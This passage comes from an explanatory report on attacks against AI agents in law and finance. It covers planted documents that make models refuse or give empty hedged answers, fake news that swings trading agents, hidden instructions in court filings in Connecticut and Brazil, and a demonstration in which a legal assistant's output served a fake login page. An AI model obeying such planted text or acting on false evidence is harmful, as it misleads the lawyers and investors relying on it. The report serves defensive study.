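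The guards are best at spotting crude commands, which current models may well ignore anyway. They fail on claims that lawyers have already approved something, which are closer to the references to authority that changed the verdicts. If that effect carries over to contracts, the guards miss the wording that is more likely to influence a model. But a claim of approval in a contract differs from a reference to authority in a judgment, and Kancelaria Skarbiec says that no controlled experiment has yet measured the effect of openly visible wording in contracts.

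The firm also describes a study in which models chose the better of two answers. Adding a fake reference to the worse answer changed GPT-4's choice in 4% to 9% of cases when the answers clearly differed in quality, and in 40% when they were close. This suggests that borderline warnings are most at risk. An agent may be fairly unlikely to dismiss an auditor's plain statement of substantial doubt, but more likely to dismiss a clause that is slightly too broad or a debt covenant that the company has nearly breached.

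### Making the model refuse

An attacker can also use a model's caution against it. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026), the attacker plants a single document that describes an invented danger connected to the subject of a harmless question. In the paper's example, the question is about someone's identity, and the document contains a made-up record of a court's protective order. The model concludes by itself that answering would be improper, even though the document doesn't tell it to refuse.

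The tests covered nine models and three general collections, none of them legal or financial, with 200 questions from each collection. An attack counted as successful if the model refused to answer, or said it couldn't answer, a question it had answered before the attack. The next table gives the results for GPT-5.2, including how often the planted document reached the top five passages and how often the attack still worked after a guard had screened new uploads.

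| Collection | Planted document in top five | Refused | Refused, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82% | 76% | 73% |
| MS MARCO | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 95% | 76% |

Once the retriever had returned the document, GPT-5.2 nearly always refused. Across all nine models and three collections, the attack succeeded in 45% to 81% of cases with the guard in place. The guard made so little difference because it screens for instructions, and this attack contains none. An older attack that explicitly told the model to refuse worked on GPT-5.2 in 88% of HotpotQA cases without the guard and in none with it.

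The attacker needs to know roughly what the question will be and must write a document for it, but doesn't need access to the victim's system. Li and colleagues prepared each document against a substitute model. Documents prepared against Llama-3-8B, a small open model, made GPT-5.2 refuse 83% of the time on the Natural Questions dataset. Li and colleagues attribute the carryover between models to developers training their models to be careful about similar subjects.

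Retrieving more passages partly defends against attacks that crowd out a warning, but it doesn't help against this one. The attack became somewhat more effective as the number of passages rose from one to ten, and it still mostly worked when the researchers put every correct source document into the prompt. A second check on whether the refusal was justified barely reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions, from 76.3% to 75.9%, because the planted document gave a plausible reason for refusing.

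Law firms may be especially exposed to this attack. Their files contain real protective orders, privileged memos and confidential settlements, so an invented restriction wouldn't look out of place. A good legal assistant should also respect real restrictions. The seller could upload a document saying that a court had sealed all information about a dispute with a customer, and the assistant might then decline to discuss that dispute. The experiments don't test this. The attack would be harder to carry out in an SEC filing, because the company's investors and lawyers would also read the invented restriction.

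Defenders can use the same reaction. Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, relays a report that researchers at Tracebit, a security company, put text asking for forbidden material next to passwords and other secrets. AI hacking agents that read it often shut down. This text contained instructions, unlike the planted documents in Li and colleagues' tests.

### An answer that says nothing useful

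In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tried to cause a failure less noticeable than a refusal. In what they call a soft failure, the model gives a fluent, relevant answer that never commits to anything. The planted document might state that the sources conflict or that the answer depends on missing facts. The model then hedges, as its training encourages it to do when the evidence is uncertain.

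In the paper's worked example, a user asks where a film takes place. Normally, the model answers with the name of the town. After the attack, its answer includes that town and two others, a claim that the records are inconsistent, and advice to consult several sources. For the going-concern question, the equivalent would be an answer that assessments of the company's finances vary, that some commentators have raised concerns, and that investors should consider a range of sources.

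Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score each answer from 1 to 5 for usefulness. They kept only questions that the system answered with a score of at least 4 without the attack. A score from 2.0 to 3.5 counted as a soft failure, and anything below 2.0 counted as a refusal. Four graduate students also scored a sample of the answers and largely agreed with its scores.

One of the three collections was FiQA, the public set of financial questions used in several earlier tests. The attack caused soft failures on 94% to 98% of FiQA questions, and no refusals, with three older models (Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2). Results varied more among newer small models, at 75% for Qwen2.5-7B, 77% for Qwen3-4B and 100% for Llama-3-8B.

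The model hedged in these cases even though it had the material for a good answer. The researchers gave it one extra passage, so that the planted document didn't push out any of the passages it would otherwise have received.

Financial questions seem to be an easy target. A simpler attack using a single unrefined document caused soft failures on 69% to 84% of FiQA questions but only 37% to 65% of those in Natural Questions. Many FiQA questions ask for advice, and models probably hedge more readily when giving financial advice than when stating where a film was set. The FiQA figures may therefore overstate the risk for more factual financial questions, such as what an annual report states.

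The attack was also weaker against larger commercial models. Documents prepared against a small Llama 2 model caused soft failures in 71% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 67% with GPT-4.1 mini and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper tested no current leading models.

Checks on the text did little. One common filter looks for passages that are unusually hard for a language model to predict, but on FiQA the planted documents were easier to predict than the genuine ones. Having the system check its citations lowered soft failures on FiQA only from 95% to 93%, presumably because the vague answer did have a source, the planted document. Self-RAG, in which the model critiques its own sources and answers, lowered soft failures to 68%, but another 24% of the questions then ended in refusal. The total failure rate hardly changed, though a quarter of the failures were now refusals, which users can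 see.

### What would the user notice?

The table applies these failures to the portfolio manager who asks whether there is doubt that the company will survive the year.

| What happened | What the manager sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning never reached the model | "The report doesn't mention any doubt" | Opening the report |
| Planted text dictated the answer | A confident "no", or a blank | Checking the cited passage, unless the attacker chose it |
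| Planted text claimed the matter was settled | "No, the auditors have resolved this" | Asking for the document that settled it |
| Planted text caused a refusal | "I can't discuss this", with a reason | The refusal itself |
| Planted text caused a soft failure | A careful paragraph without a conclusion | Noticing that the question is still open |

A false "no" is probably the most dangerous result, because it looks exactly like a correct answer about a healthy company. But the answer is on record and contradicts the annual report, so a reader who finds the warning there will know that the agent was wrong.

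A soft failure is harder to prove. Companies usually hedge a real going-concern disclosure by describing their plans for dealing with the doubt, so a vague summary can pass for a balanced one. Zhang and colleagues expect users to blame gaps in the documents instead of suspecting an attack. In their tests, standard refusal-detection software found almost no refusals. However, a vague answer may still mention the warning, as the film answer mentioned the right town, and an experienced analyst might follow that up.

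Even a refusal is easy to miss when a firm doesn't use the system in conversation. A law firm may run the same 30 questions over 200 contracts and read the results as a spreadsheet. A refusal might appear as an empty cell, and an instruction to record no finding would produce the same "not specified" that appears when a contract doesn't address the question. With 6,000 cells, nobody is likely to open the contract behind each empty one.

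The refusal and soft-failure experiments used direct questions, where the user knows what the answer should cover. In a one-page note, the model could leave the subject out without refusing or hedging. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their attack might also work on summaries, but they didn't test this.

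## Can false evidence mislead a financial agent without giving it any instruction?

A false news report can change what a trading agent does even if it contains no instructions for the agent. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, found that invented news changed a small agent's decision in 62% of simulated attempts, while planted instructions changed it in 14%. They counted any change in the decision as a success, so the 62% measures how easily the agent is swayed, not how much money a victim would lose.

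### Commands and false facts

Suppose the analyst agent finds the going-concern warning in the annual report and then searches the news, where an attacker has posted a false report that the company's bank has agreed to extend its loans. The agent concludes that the danger has passed and tells the investors so in its note. The post contained no instructions, and the agent read the annual report in light of recent news, as its operator wanted.

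False evidence takes effect when the agent follows the operator's instructions, so unlike a planted command, it doesn't have to override them. The scope claims in the contract tests, such as a false statement that both sides' lawyers had approved a clause, are also false evidence.

Prompt-injection guards are little help against false evidence. Wang and Saxena point out that a false report of an executive's arrest can have the same wording as a true one. A filter that checks only the text can't block the false report without also blocking the true one. Telling them apart takes information from outside the text, such as who published the report or whether a second source confirms it.

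*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that false evidence can mislead a retrieval system. The attacker picked a question and a wrong answer, then added passages supporting that answer to the document store. Each passage had to rank among the top results retrieved for the question and then lead the model to give the wrong answer. Wang and Saxena's review of trading systems cites a 90% success rate with five planted passages per question in a store of millions of texts. The questions were general, not legal or financial.

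That attacker had to write to the document store and know the question in advance. A news feed is easier to reach, because anyone can post on social media.

### One public post

In Wang and Saxena's attack, the attacker can only post text where the agent's news feed will pick it up. The attacker doesn't know the agent's instructions or which model it runs on, can't break into a news agency, and has no money to trade with.

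The agent was about 130 lines of code around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. For each of 15 US stocks, it received recent prices, standard indicators of the price trend and a news feed. It answered buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares. The tests produced about 10,000 decisions in total.

The baseline was the agent's decision without any fake text. An attack counted as successful if the action or the number of shares differed from that baseline. Random variation doesn't explain the changes, because all 150 repeat runs without fake text gave the baseline decision.

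| What the attacker added | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| An invented event, such as an executive's arrest | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| The same conclusion from several supposed sources | 62% |
| A short selection of evidence | 53% |
| A claim that opinion had turned, with no facts | 51% |
| **All five kinds of information** | **62%** |
| **Planted instructions** | **14%** |

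The gap between the last two rows is a little smaller than it looks, because a quarter of the planted instructions tried to misuse tools and this agent had no tools. The remaining instructions succeeded 16% of the time. The planted instructions were also fairly crude. In the simulated brokerage described earlier, better-disguised instructions in tool descriptions worked about half the time against newer models. The test shows that false news can succeed where simple commands fail, but not that commands are harmless.

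Two invented events, a chief executive's arrest and a finance chief's admission that revenue figures were inflated, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Repeated runs on the same stock are nearly identical, so Wang and Saxena count each stock once. The result, 15 successes out of 15, is compatible with a true success rate from 78% to 100%.

The effect also depended on what the agent would have decided without the false evidence. Invented indicators changed 91% of its decisions when it would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would otherwise have bought. In the second case, the real indicators in the prompt already supported buying. Fake news about a company other than the one the agent was considering changed only 7% of decisions.

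### How much depends on the wording?

When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest story, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. They conclude that the agent reacts to signs of credibility more than to the claim itself. Describing the news as unconfirmed cut the success rates of such stories by 60% to 80%.

The evidence for the fall to zero is thin. It comes from one story about one stock, with five runs for each wording, and five runs of an agent this consistent are not much better than one. One of the phrases removed as a source mentioned a trading halt, which is itself a fact about the market, so removing it also changed part of the claim.

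A study of forecasting systems got a different result. According to Wang and Saxena, *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested such systems with planted articles and found that the claimed publisher made no difference. Credibility cues may matter much more for some agents than for others.

The attack still worked in all 60 runs where the fake report was mixed in with other news, as many as 240 other items. But those items were general market commentary, and none contradicted the fake report that a company's chief executive had been arrested. In practice, the company would probably deny such a report within hours.

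### What a changed decision is worth

An attack in these tests could succeed and still leave the victim better off, because the attacker controlled the agent's trades but not the stock prices. Wang and Saxena ran the agent through two months of real prices on six stocks, with $10,000 of its own and $10,000 of borrowed money. A single fake report made little difference on average, with a gain of $30 for good news and $125 for bad. Repeated fake good news raised the average account by $1,309, mostly because one stock rose sharply, while repeated fake bad news lowered it by $309.

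The agent owned no shares in the main test. Its instructions describe selling as a way to close a position, yet a change from "hold" to "sell" counted as a successful attack. A real broker might reject an order to sell shares that the customer doesn't own, or treat it as a bet that the price will fall.

However, in the tests with invented events, 474 of the 543 changed decisions (87%) moved in the direction the attacker wanted. With vague stories about market mood, 52% did, which is no better than chance.

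### Larger models and teams of agents

GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, changed its decision in 44% of runs on five of the strongest attacks, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. It ignored invented indicators and invented agreement between sources, presumably because it could compare them with the real figures in the prompt. It had no way to check invented events, which still worked 93% of the time.

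GPT-5 did no better overall, with attacks working 45% of the time. Invented events worked less often on it (43%), but invented indicators, which had no effect on GPT-4o, worked 60% of the time. These comparisons cover only five attacks on five stocks, and all three models now have successors.

Most of the tests labelled the fake text as adversarial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when that label was present. When Wang and Saxena removed the label and put the same text at the top of the feed as an ordinary headline, the model changed its decision 46% of the time. Under the same conditions, three small models from OpenAI and Google changed theirs in 60% to 72% of runs. The main results may therefore understate the risk from an unlabelled post, though the unlabelled test used only the 12 fake events that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini.

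They also split the trading decision between several agents, arranged as a chain, a star or a debate. In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to the trader. In the star, three analysts work separately and a fourth agent combines their views for the trader. In the debate, three analysts discuss the stock for two rounds and the trader reads the whole discussion. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed, on eight stocks with one fake text of each kind.

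| Kind of false information | One agent | Chain | Star | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented event | 100 | 12 | 12 | 100 |
| Invented indicators | 88 | 28 | 3 | 78 |
| Several supposed sources | 88 | 53 | 10 | 88 |
| Selected evidence | 62 | 47 | 20 | 88 |
| Claim about opinion | 38 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| **Average** | **75** | **28** | **9** | **74** |

Debate gave almost no protection. The analysts repeated the false story to each other until it looked like a consensus, and the trader acted on it. In the star and chain setups, the false story also got into the analysts' reports every time, but the trader received a more hedged version and usually did nothing.

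The star's 9% might partly reflect an unwillingness to act on any dramatic news. On an ordinary feed, it traded as often as the single agent, but each traded only one stock out of eight. The researchers don't report giving it a true story about an arrest, which it might also have ignored.

### Does anyone check the source?

Most designers of academic trading systems have not planned for false news. From 127 papers, Wang and Saxena's September 2026 review selected 15 that describe a specific trading system in enough detail to assess, and two reviewers rated each system against a fixed checklist. Fourteen of the 15 systems read news, but none of their papers describes both recording where the news came from and checking it against other sources.

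Eight systems got partial credit for protecting their sources. Two used curated or simulated inputs, and the other six combined several opinions, for example through voting or debate. Debate did badly in the later experiment, so some of that credit may be generous. The same two people wrote the review and the fake-news study, so the papers aren't independent evidence.

Three newer models, also tested for the review, each held 300 shares of a stock and received a report that the SEC was investigating the company. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a similar story changed only 29% of decisions, perhaps because that agent had no shares to sell. The report given to the newer models named no source, which is another reason to doubt that fake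 news needs one to influence an agent.

The next tests replayed hoaxes that had once fooled people. In 2000, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the company Emulex in 16 minutes. All three models sold every time they read a version with the company's name changed. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US shares briefly lost an estimated $136 billion. After reading that tweet, DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases and Gemini in 96%.

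Luna was more careful with the White House story and with a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and in 307 of those it wrote that the news needed confirmation. A model can evidently flag unconfirmed news without special instructions, although Luna didn't do so for the Emulex release.

Gemini's result also shows why old hoaxes make a poor test. The researchers had replaced Barack Obama's name in the tweet with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and its explanations usually identified the tweet as the 2013 hack or a hoax. Its training data probably covered the event, but wouldn't cover a new hoax.

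One false report can reach many agents at once. In a simulated market, the report of an investigation caused a price fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% with 200. The timing mattered a great deal, because the agents all decided within the same four minutes. When each agent kept its own schedule, even 400 of them caused such a fall in only 13% of runs. (Spreading false news to move a share price can also be illegal market manipulation.)

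### True facts that outweigh a warning

A company can mislead the analyst agent using only true statements, by surrounding its going-concern warning with favourable facts such as a new customer, lower costs and a promising meeting with its bank. Unlike in an attack that pushes the warning out of the top-k results, the agent reads the warning but gives it too little weight.

An invented example shows how true facts can mislead. Suppose there are ten facts that an analyst might consider about any company. Each one is favourable with probability 0.7 if the company is healthy and 0.4 if it is failing. The agent starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, then reads four facts, all true and all favourable. If it treats them as a random sample, the odds that the company is healthy are

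(0.7 / 0.4)⁴ ≈ 9.4

to 1, or a probability of about 90%. But if the company chose which facts to present, it only needed to have four favourable ones among the ten. That is true of 98.9% of healthy companies and 61.8% of failing ones, so the odds are

0.989 / 0.618 ≈ 1.6

to 1, or a probability of about 62%. The facts haven't changed, but they are much weaker evidence once the agent allows for who selected them.

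The selected-evidence attack in *Fake News, Real Crashes* comes closest to testing whether false evidence alone can mislead a financial agent. It changed 53% of decisions in the main experiment, but it isn't a clean test because the example that Wang and Saxena publish lists a few favourable developments and includes an instruction to consider only those. The same developments are also unlikely to have been true of all 15 companies.

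Selected evidence got past the star more often than any other kind of false information, at 20%, and debate raised its success rate from 62% to 88%. This may be because a one-sided list doesn't contradict anything the other analysts can see. But that experiment used only one such text, so the result could also be due to its particular wording.

A better experiment would put a real going-concern warning and true, favourable facts in the same prompt, without telling the agent which to use. The researchers would then check whether the agent's note mentioned the warning and how much weight the agent gave it.

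### Other studies of trading agents

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested subtler falsehoods in *AutoRedTrader*. They changed small details in real Bitcoin news, such as a figure, a date or the reason for a price move. They kept only versions that stayed close to the original and that a detector was unlikely to flag. The attacker learned from each round which kinds of change had affected the agent's decisions. It could also add text to the agent's instructions to encourage a bias such as overconfidence.

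This attacker had far more access than someone who can only post, and supplied 69% of the news items the agent retrieved, but changed just 26.67% of decisions. An altered detail is probably less persuasive than news of an executive's arrest, though the two studies also used different agents and markets. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison on the same agent and found that general-purpose methods of producing misinformation did worse than theirs.

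Rizvani and colleagues, whose work Wang and Saxena summarise, altered one day's headlines with lookalike characters and hidden text. Human readers wouldn't notice the changes, but the language models that rated the headlines for a trading system reacted to them.

| Study | What the attacker can do | How it measures success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | Add passages to the document store for a known question | The system gives the attacker's answer | 90% |
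| Wang and Saxena | Publish one post | Any change in the action or number of shares | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | Alter news, learn from the agent's reactions and edit part of its instructions | Any changed decision | 26.67% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Alter one day of headlines | Loss of annual return | Up to 17.7 percentage points |

The last row is the only one that measures harm in money, and it gives the worst case.

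Wang and Saxena also describe two studies of multi-agent trading systems. Na and colleagues concluded that no arrangement of agents was inherently robust. Sua and colleagues found that a good arrangement, with suitable instructions for the coordinating agent, could limit the effect of misleading posts. Both findings fit the large difference between the star and debate arrangements.

### Credit, due diligence and research reports

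Agents that assess loans, examine a company before a purchase or write research notes are all vulnerable to false evidence, because their operators tell them to rely on documents and they can't tell from the wording alone whether a document is true. The damage depends partly on what the agent may do by itself. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI agents in commerce, distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from agents that only advise to agents that manage money without approval for each transaction. The investment firm's analyst agent is at the lowest level, because a portfolio manager reads its note and decides what to do.

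These jobs also leave more time for checking. A trading agent that waits an hour for confirmation may miss its target price, but a law firm examining an acquisition usually has weeks. If a document says that a bank has extended the manufacturer's loans, the buyer's lawyers can ask the bank.

A second source may be harder to find for private information, however. Other news outlets would report the arrest of a well-known chief executive, but the only evidence of a private company's agreement with a supplier may be the copy that the seller uploaded. Loan applicants also supply much of the evidence about themselves and have a reason to make it look better than it is.

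Most existing research on credit studies models that take numbers as input, rather than agents that read documents. Zeng and colleagues list attacks that change the numbers given to systems for credit, fraud detection and financial reporting. Some of these attacks make small changes to a company's figures that follow accounting rules but alter a model's prediction. An agent that reads a forged letter from an employer, or an optimistic business plan, might be easier or harder to fool than these models.

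None of the trading experiments described here measured whether false evidence makes an agent approve a bad loan or leave a risk out of a report. Their success rates don't transfer directly to those tasks, because a trading agent chooses between buying, selling and holding, while a research note can be partly wrong. For example, a note might mention the going-concern warning but wrongly say it has been resolved.

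The experiments also didn't test an anonymous post against an auditor's signed statement. GPT-4o ignored invented indicators when the prompt contained real ones, so a false claim that contradicts the annual report may well fail. A false claim about something that happened after the report was published, such as new bank funding, is more dangerous because nothing in the report contradicts it.

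## What attacks have been found in real courts and legal products?

In 2026, courts in Connecticut and Brazil caught people hiding instructions to AI systems in their filings. A few months earlier, researchers had demonstrated that a hidden passage could make a legal AI assistant trick lawyers into revealing their passwords. None of these cases involved a confirmed leak of privileged documents or a loss caused by a suppressed warning.

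### Connecticut: a filing that no AI was reading

On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut's Superior Court without a lawyer, filed a motion containing an instruction to AI models in tiny white text. The court's chief clerk had refused his earlier request for a default, which is a ruling against a party that fails to respond as the rules require. The instruction, placed under the motion's heading and again at the end, was for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the motion and help reverse the clerk's refusal. A second filing that day contained a shorter version.

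Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the file on paper. On 31 July he ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott hid more text in his next filing, and on the morning of the hearing, 4 August, he hid a greeting and a link to a cartoon video. He told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were jokes.

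The judge didn't believe him. The audit explanation is also weak because a hidden instruction to mention having read the filing would have worked just as well for an audit, without favouring Elliott's motion.

*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision of 6 August at length. No AI reads the court's filings, so the concealed text influenced nothing, but Spader punished the attempt. Elliott may continue his case but must file everything on paper and in person. Printing removes white text, though Elliott told the news site 404 Media that faint grey text might survive printing and scanning.

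404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* gives the size of the hidden type as 3-point, while an article by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq gives it as 4-point. The court describes it only as "tiny-point type" in the passage of the decision that Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reproduces. The size doesn't affect the attack, since text extraction usually ignores it.

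404 Media tested the hidden instruction by uploading the motion to ChatGPT and asking for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When the reporters asked about prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was one informal test, and a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence. ChatGPT also seems to have mentioned the hidden text only when asked, so a lawyer who wanted just a summary might not have learned of it. Techdirt describes similar tests by lawyers, in which some models pointed out the hidden text and others didn't.

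The defendant's lawyers were another possible target. Harris Beach Murtha points out that they also had to read the motion, and that they may use AI even though the court doesn't.

### Parauapebas: an instruction to argue badly

The Connecticut judge found no American decision on the subject, so he cited one from a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, using a translation by Google's Gemini. An article published by OAB-MT, another state's bar association, dates the ruling to 12 May 2026. A worker had claimed unpaid wages and overtime, and his two lawyers had put white text on a white background in the opening petition.

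Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* translates the text, which instructed an AI to respond to the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. The judge concluded that the lawyers had targeted any AI used by the other side or the court. Jones Walker describes the target as the court's AI, but challenging a claimant's documents is mainly the defendant's job. If the defendant's lawyer had drafted a reply with an assistant that obeyed the instruction, the reply would have looked complete but omitted the best objections. This makes the case the closest of the three to suppression.

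All of Brazil's labour courts use Galileu, a system that helps judges and staff draft rulings, according to Marques in *Prompt injection*. Zeller, citing the Brazilian news outlet G1, reports that Galileu raised an alert and automatically blocked the suspicious text. The judge changed the font colour, read the instruction, and fined the lawyers 10% of the amount claimed, or about R$84,000 (US$16,000). He cleared their client, who had neither the knowledge nor the access to alter the petition, according to TecnoAndroid's *Prompt injection in tribunale*.

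The instruction did not affect the outcome, but Galileu was only part of the reason. The defendant never answered the claim, so there was no reply to weaken, and the worker won part of his claim by default. Galileu also protects only the court, so a defendant's lawyer who gave the petition to a commercial assistant would have depended on that assistant's own checks.

### More attempts in Brazil

More cases followed the one in Parauapebas. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) lists several, though the article also promotes a company's detector. Sampi's *Fraude com IA em ações judiciais faz Justiça punir advogado em SP* (2026) describes one from São Paulo's state courts.

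| Court | Reported in 2026 | Aim of the hidden text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo state courts | May | Free legal aid and an urgent order for the claimant | Requests rejected, fine of ten times the monthly minimum wage |
| Superior Court of Justice, criminal appeal | September | A reading that favoured the defence | Referral to the bar and prosecutors |
| Superior Court of Justice, a city's appeal | September | Not reported | Fine of 10% of the amount in dispute |
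| Supreme Court, first case | September | Success of the appeal | Fine of two minimum wages |
| Supreme Court, second case | October | Refusal of commands from "GPT" | Fine of R$5,000 |
| São Paulo labour court | October | A draft judgment dismissing the claim | Fine of ten minimum wages |

In the first Supreme Court case, the lawyer admitted hiding the text in his filing and said anguish had driven him to it, according to *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026). Justice Cristiano Zanin, who was handling the appeal, denied using AI for his votes.

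Maia's (2026) *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* also reports the second case, in which the lawyer represented a man accused over the attacks on Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. Notícias Manhã's *Moraes multa advogado em R$ 5 mil por tentar burlar STF* reports that he said another lawyer had written the document and that he had filed it without knowing about the hidden text. Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined him anyway. The hidden text's wording is odd for an attempt to win a case, since a model that obeyed it might have refused to work on the document.

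His explanation is possible, because lawyers copy from each other's drafts and from online templates. Copying also makes attempts hard to count. The São Paulo petitions came from one lawyer who used a standard text, so counting filings would make one person's decision look like many attacks.

Brazil's courts use AI on filings and have started to check for hidden text, so they find attempts that other courts would miss. These cases therefore don't show that Brazilian lawyers are unusually dishonest. In the second Supreme Court case, a security module in the court's AI platform detected the text, and the São Paulo judges found hidden text while using AI tools under supervision. The president of the Superior Court of Justice has since ordered staff to record such attempts in the case files. In a technical note, the council that oversees Brazil's courts extends the concern to attachments, metadata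 and text recovered from scanned pages (CNJ, 2026).

Everyone in the table also used a crude method. A court can find white text by checking for it, but that check won't reveal a false statement, in ordinary black type, that both sides have settled a point. The public record therefore probably underrepresents the attacks that prompt-injection guards had the most trouble detecting in contracts.

### Vincent: a quotation that became a login page

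vLex makes Vincent, a research assistant for lawyers. PromptArmor, a security company that sells protection against this kind of flaw, published its findings in *CaseBreak* after vLex had fixed the problem. Jones Walker dates the test to December 2025.

In the demonstration, a lawyer uploads a document found online, such as a study of case law. The document contains a made-up witness quotation in white text, and part of the quotation is web-page code. When the lawyer asks Vincent to list the document's direct quotations, Vincent includes the made-up one, and the lawyer's browser runs the code as if it were part of Vincent's page. A copy of the vLex login screen, loaded from the attacker's website, then covers the chat. Anything the lawyer types into the fake screen goes to the attacker.

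Jones Walker calls this technique identical to the one used in the two courts. The text was hidden in the same way, but in Vincent's case it wasn't an instruction to the model. Vincent repeated quotations, as its user had asked, and the damage came from software that treated the answer as code. A guard that checks for commands to the model could easily let such a document through.

PromptArmor also found that Vincent's answers could run small programs in the user's browser. Vincent stored its chats, so a planted program could have run again each time someone opened the chat. PromptArmor says an attacker might have used this to take over a user's session and reach client data, among other things. It demonstrated the false login page, but only inferred from the flaw that client files could have been stolen. It reports no victims.

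The number of people at risk is also uncertain. PromptArmor cites vLex's claim to have thousands of legal teams as customers, including eight of the ten largest global law firms. Jones Walker's figure of more than 200,000 covers the firms, bar associations and governments that use the whole vLex platform. Neither figure is the number of lawyers who uploaded a hostile document.

### What stopped each attack

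| Case | What happened | Why it did no known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | A real attempt | No court AI read the filing, and a judge noticed the white space |
| Parauapebas | A real attempt | Galileu flagged the text, and the defendant never replied |
| Vincent | A demonstration by researchers | PromptArmor reported the flaw, and vLex fixed it |

Parauapebas is the only one of these cases in which a technical safeguard stopped a real attacker, and luck also helped. EchoLeak, like the Vincent case, was a working demonstration on a widely used product, with no known victim.

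The closest example of a real leak is the files that researchers found exposed in custom GPTs, though this doesn't show that anyone misused them. There is even less evidence of suppression. The three cases include planted text at most, and a confirmed case would also need evidence that the text made an agent leave out a warning and that someone lost money by relying on the answer.

### How often do people hide text for an AI to read?

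Court cases can't show how common hidden injections are, because nobody knows how many filings the courts checked. The nearest measurement comes from hiring, where Zhang and colleagues (2026, in a separate paper from those on extraction and soft failures) examined nearly 200,000 résumés and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. Most contained false data rather than commands. For example, an applicant might hide a list of skills they don't have, hoping that screening software will count them.

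The earlier estimate of how many of a guard's alarms would be real also assumed that 1% of contracts were hostile. But if most of the injections are false data rather than commands, less than 0.5% of documents contain commands. With the same guard, which catches 90% of commands and wrongly flags about 12% of clean contracts, fewer than 4% of alarms would point to a planted command, and most of the false data would get through.

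The rate for contracts and filings could well be lower. A job applicant sends the same document to many employers, usually risks only a rejection, and can reasonably expect software to read it first. A lawyer who hides text in a filing has to sign the filing and put it in a public record, and can lose the right to practise. Companies negotiating a contract exchange drafts and often compare versions, which can reveal added text.

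But a contract can be worth far more than a job application, and the seller may know that the buyer's lawyers use an AI tool. Litigants who represent themselves don't risk losing a law licence. The résumé figure also covers only hidden text, while the most promising attacks on contract reviewers use visible text.

A rate per document can also mislead, because a law firm would care about the share of acquisitions that are attacked. Suppose each seller uploads 200 contracts, and one seller in 100 alters one of them. One acquisition in 100 is then under attack, although only one contract in 20,000 has been altered.

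### Why a successful attack might never become public

Artificial Lawyer's *PromptArmor To Protect Lawyers From GenAI Vendor Security Risks* (2025) said "we don't know" whether such vulnerabilities occur in legal products. The disclosure about Vincent has since shown that they do, but not how often anyone exploits them.

A successful suppression attack is hard to notice, let alone report. If the company with the going-concern warning fails a year later, the investment firm may find the warning in the annual report and conclude that the agent made an ordinary mistake. To discover the attack, someone would have to look for planted text in the original file and work out which passages the agent had received, and by then the firm may no longer have the logs.

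Leaks can be just as hard to notice. A seller who obtains the buyer's memo on price has good reason to keep quiet about it and negotiate harder, and the buyer might notice only that the seller seemed well informed.

A law firm that discovers a leak has reasons to keep it quiet. Publicity could draw attention to the leaked material, frighten other clients and invite claims for compensation. The firm's professional duties may require it to tell the affected client, but a client in the middle of an acquisition is unlikely to want publicity either. An investment firm that disclosed an attack would have to admit that it relied on a summary nobody had checked. Failed attempts in court are more likely to become public, because judges publish their decisions and benefit from deterring others.

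A small calculation shows how little an empty public record proves. Suppose firms notice one successful attack in ten and make one in ten of those public, so that each attack has a 1% chance of becoming known. If there had been 100 successful attacks, the chance that none had come to light would be

(1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Both fractions are guesses. Very large losses would probably be harder to hide, since investors sue and lawsuits force companies to hand over documents. If attacks on these agents had caused many such losses, some would probably have surfaced. But lawsuits take years, and most firms have used these agents for only a short time.

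## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A permission filter can reliably keep a paralegal from retrieving partners' memos, and limits on where the assistant can send data can stop many of the leaks caused by planted text. Suppressed warnings are harder to prevent. Several defences against false documents work by deleting passages, so they can also remove genuine warnings. In one test, such a defence discarded more than 90% of the retrieved passages with no attack under way.

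### Permission checks

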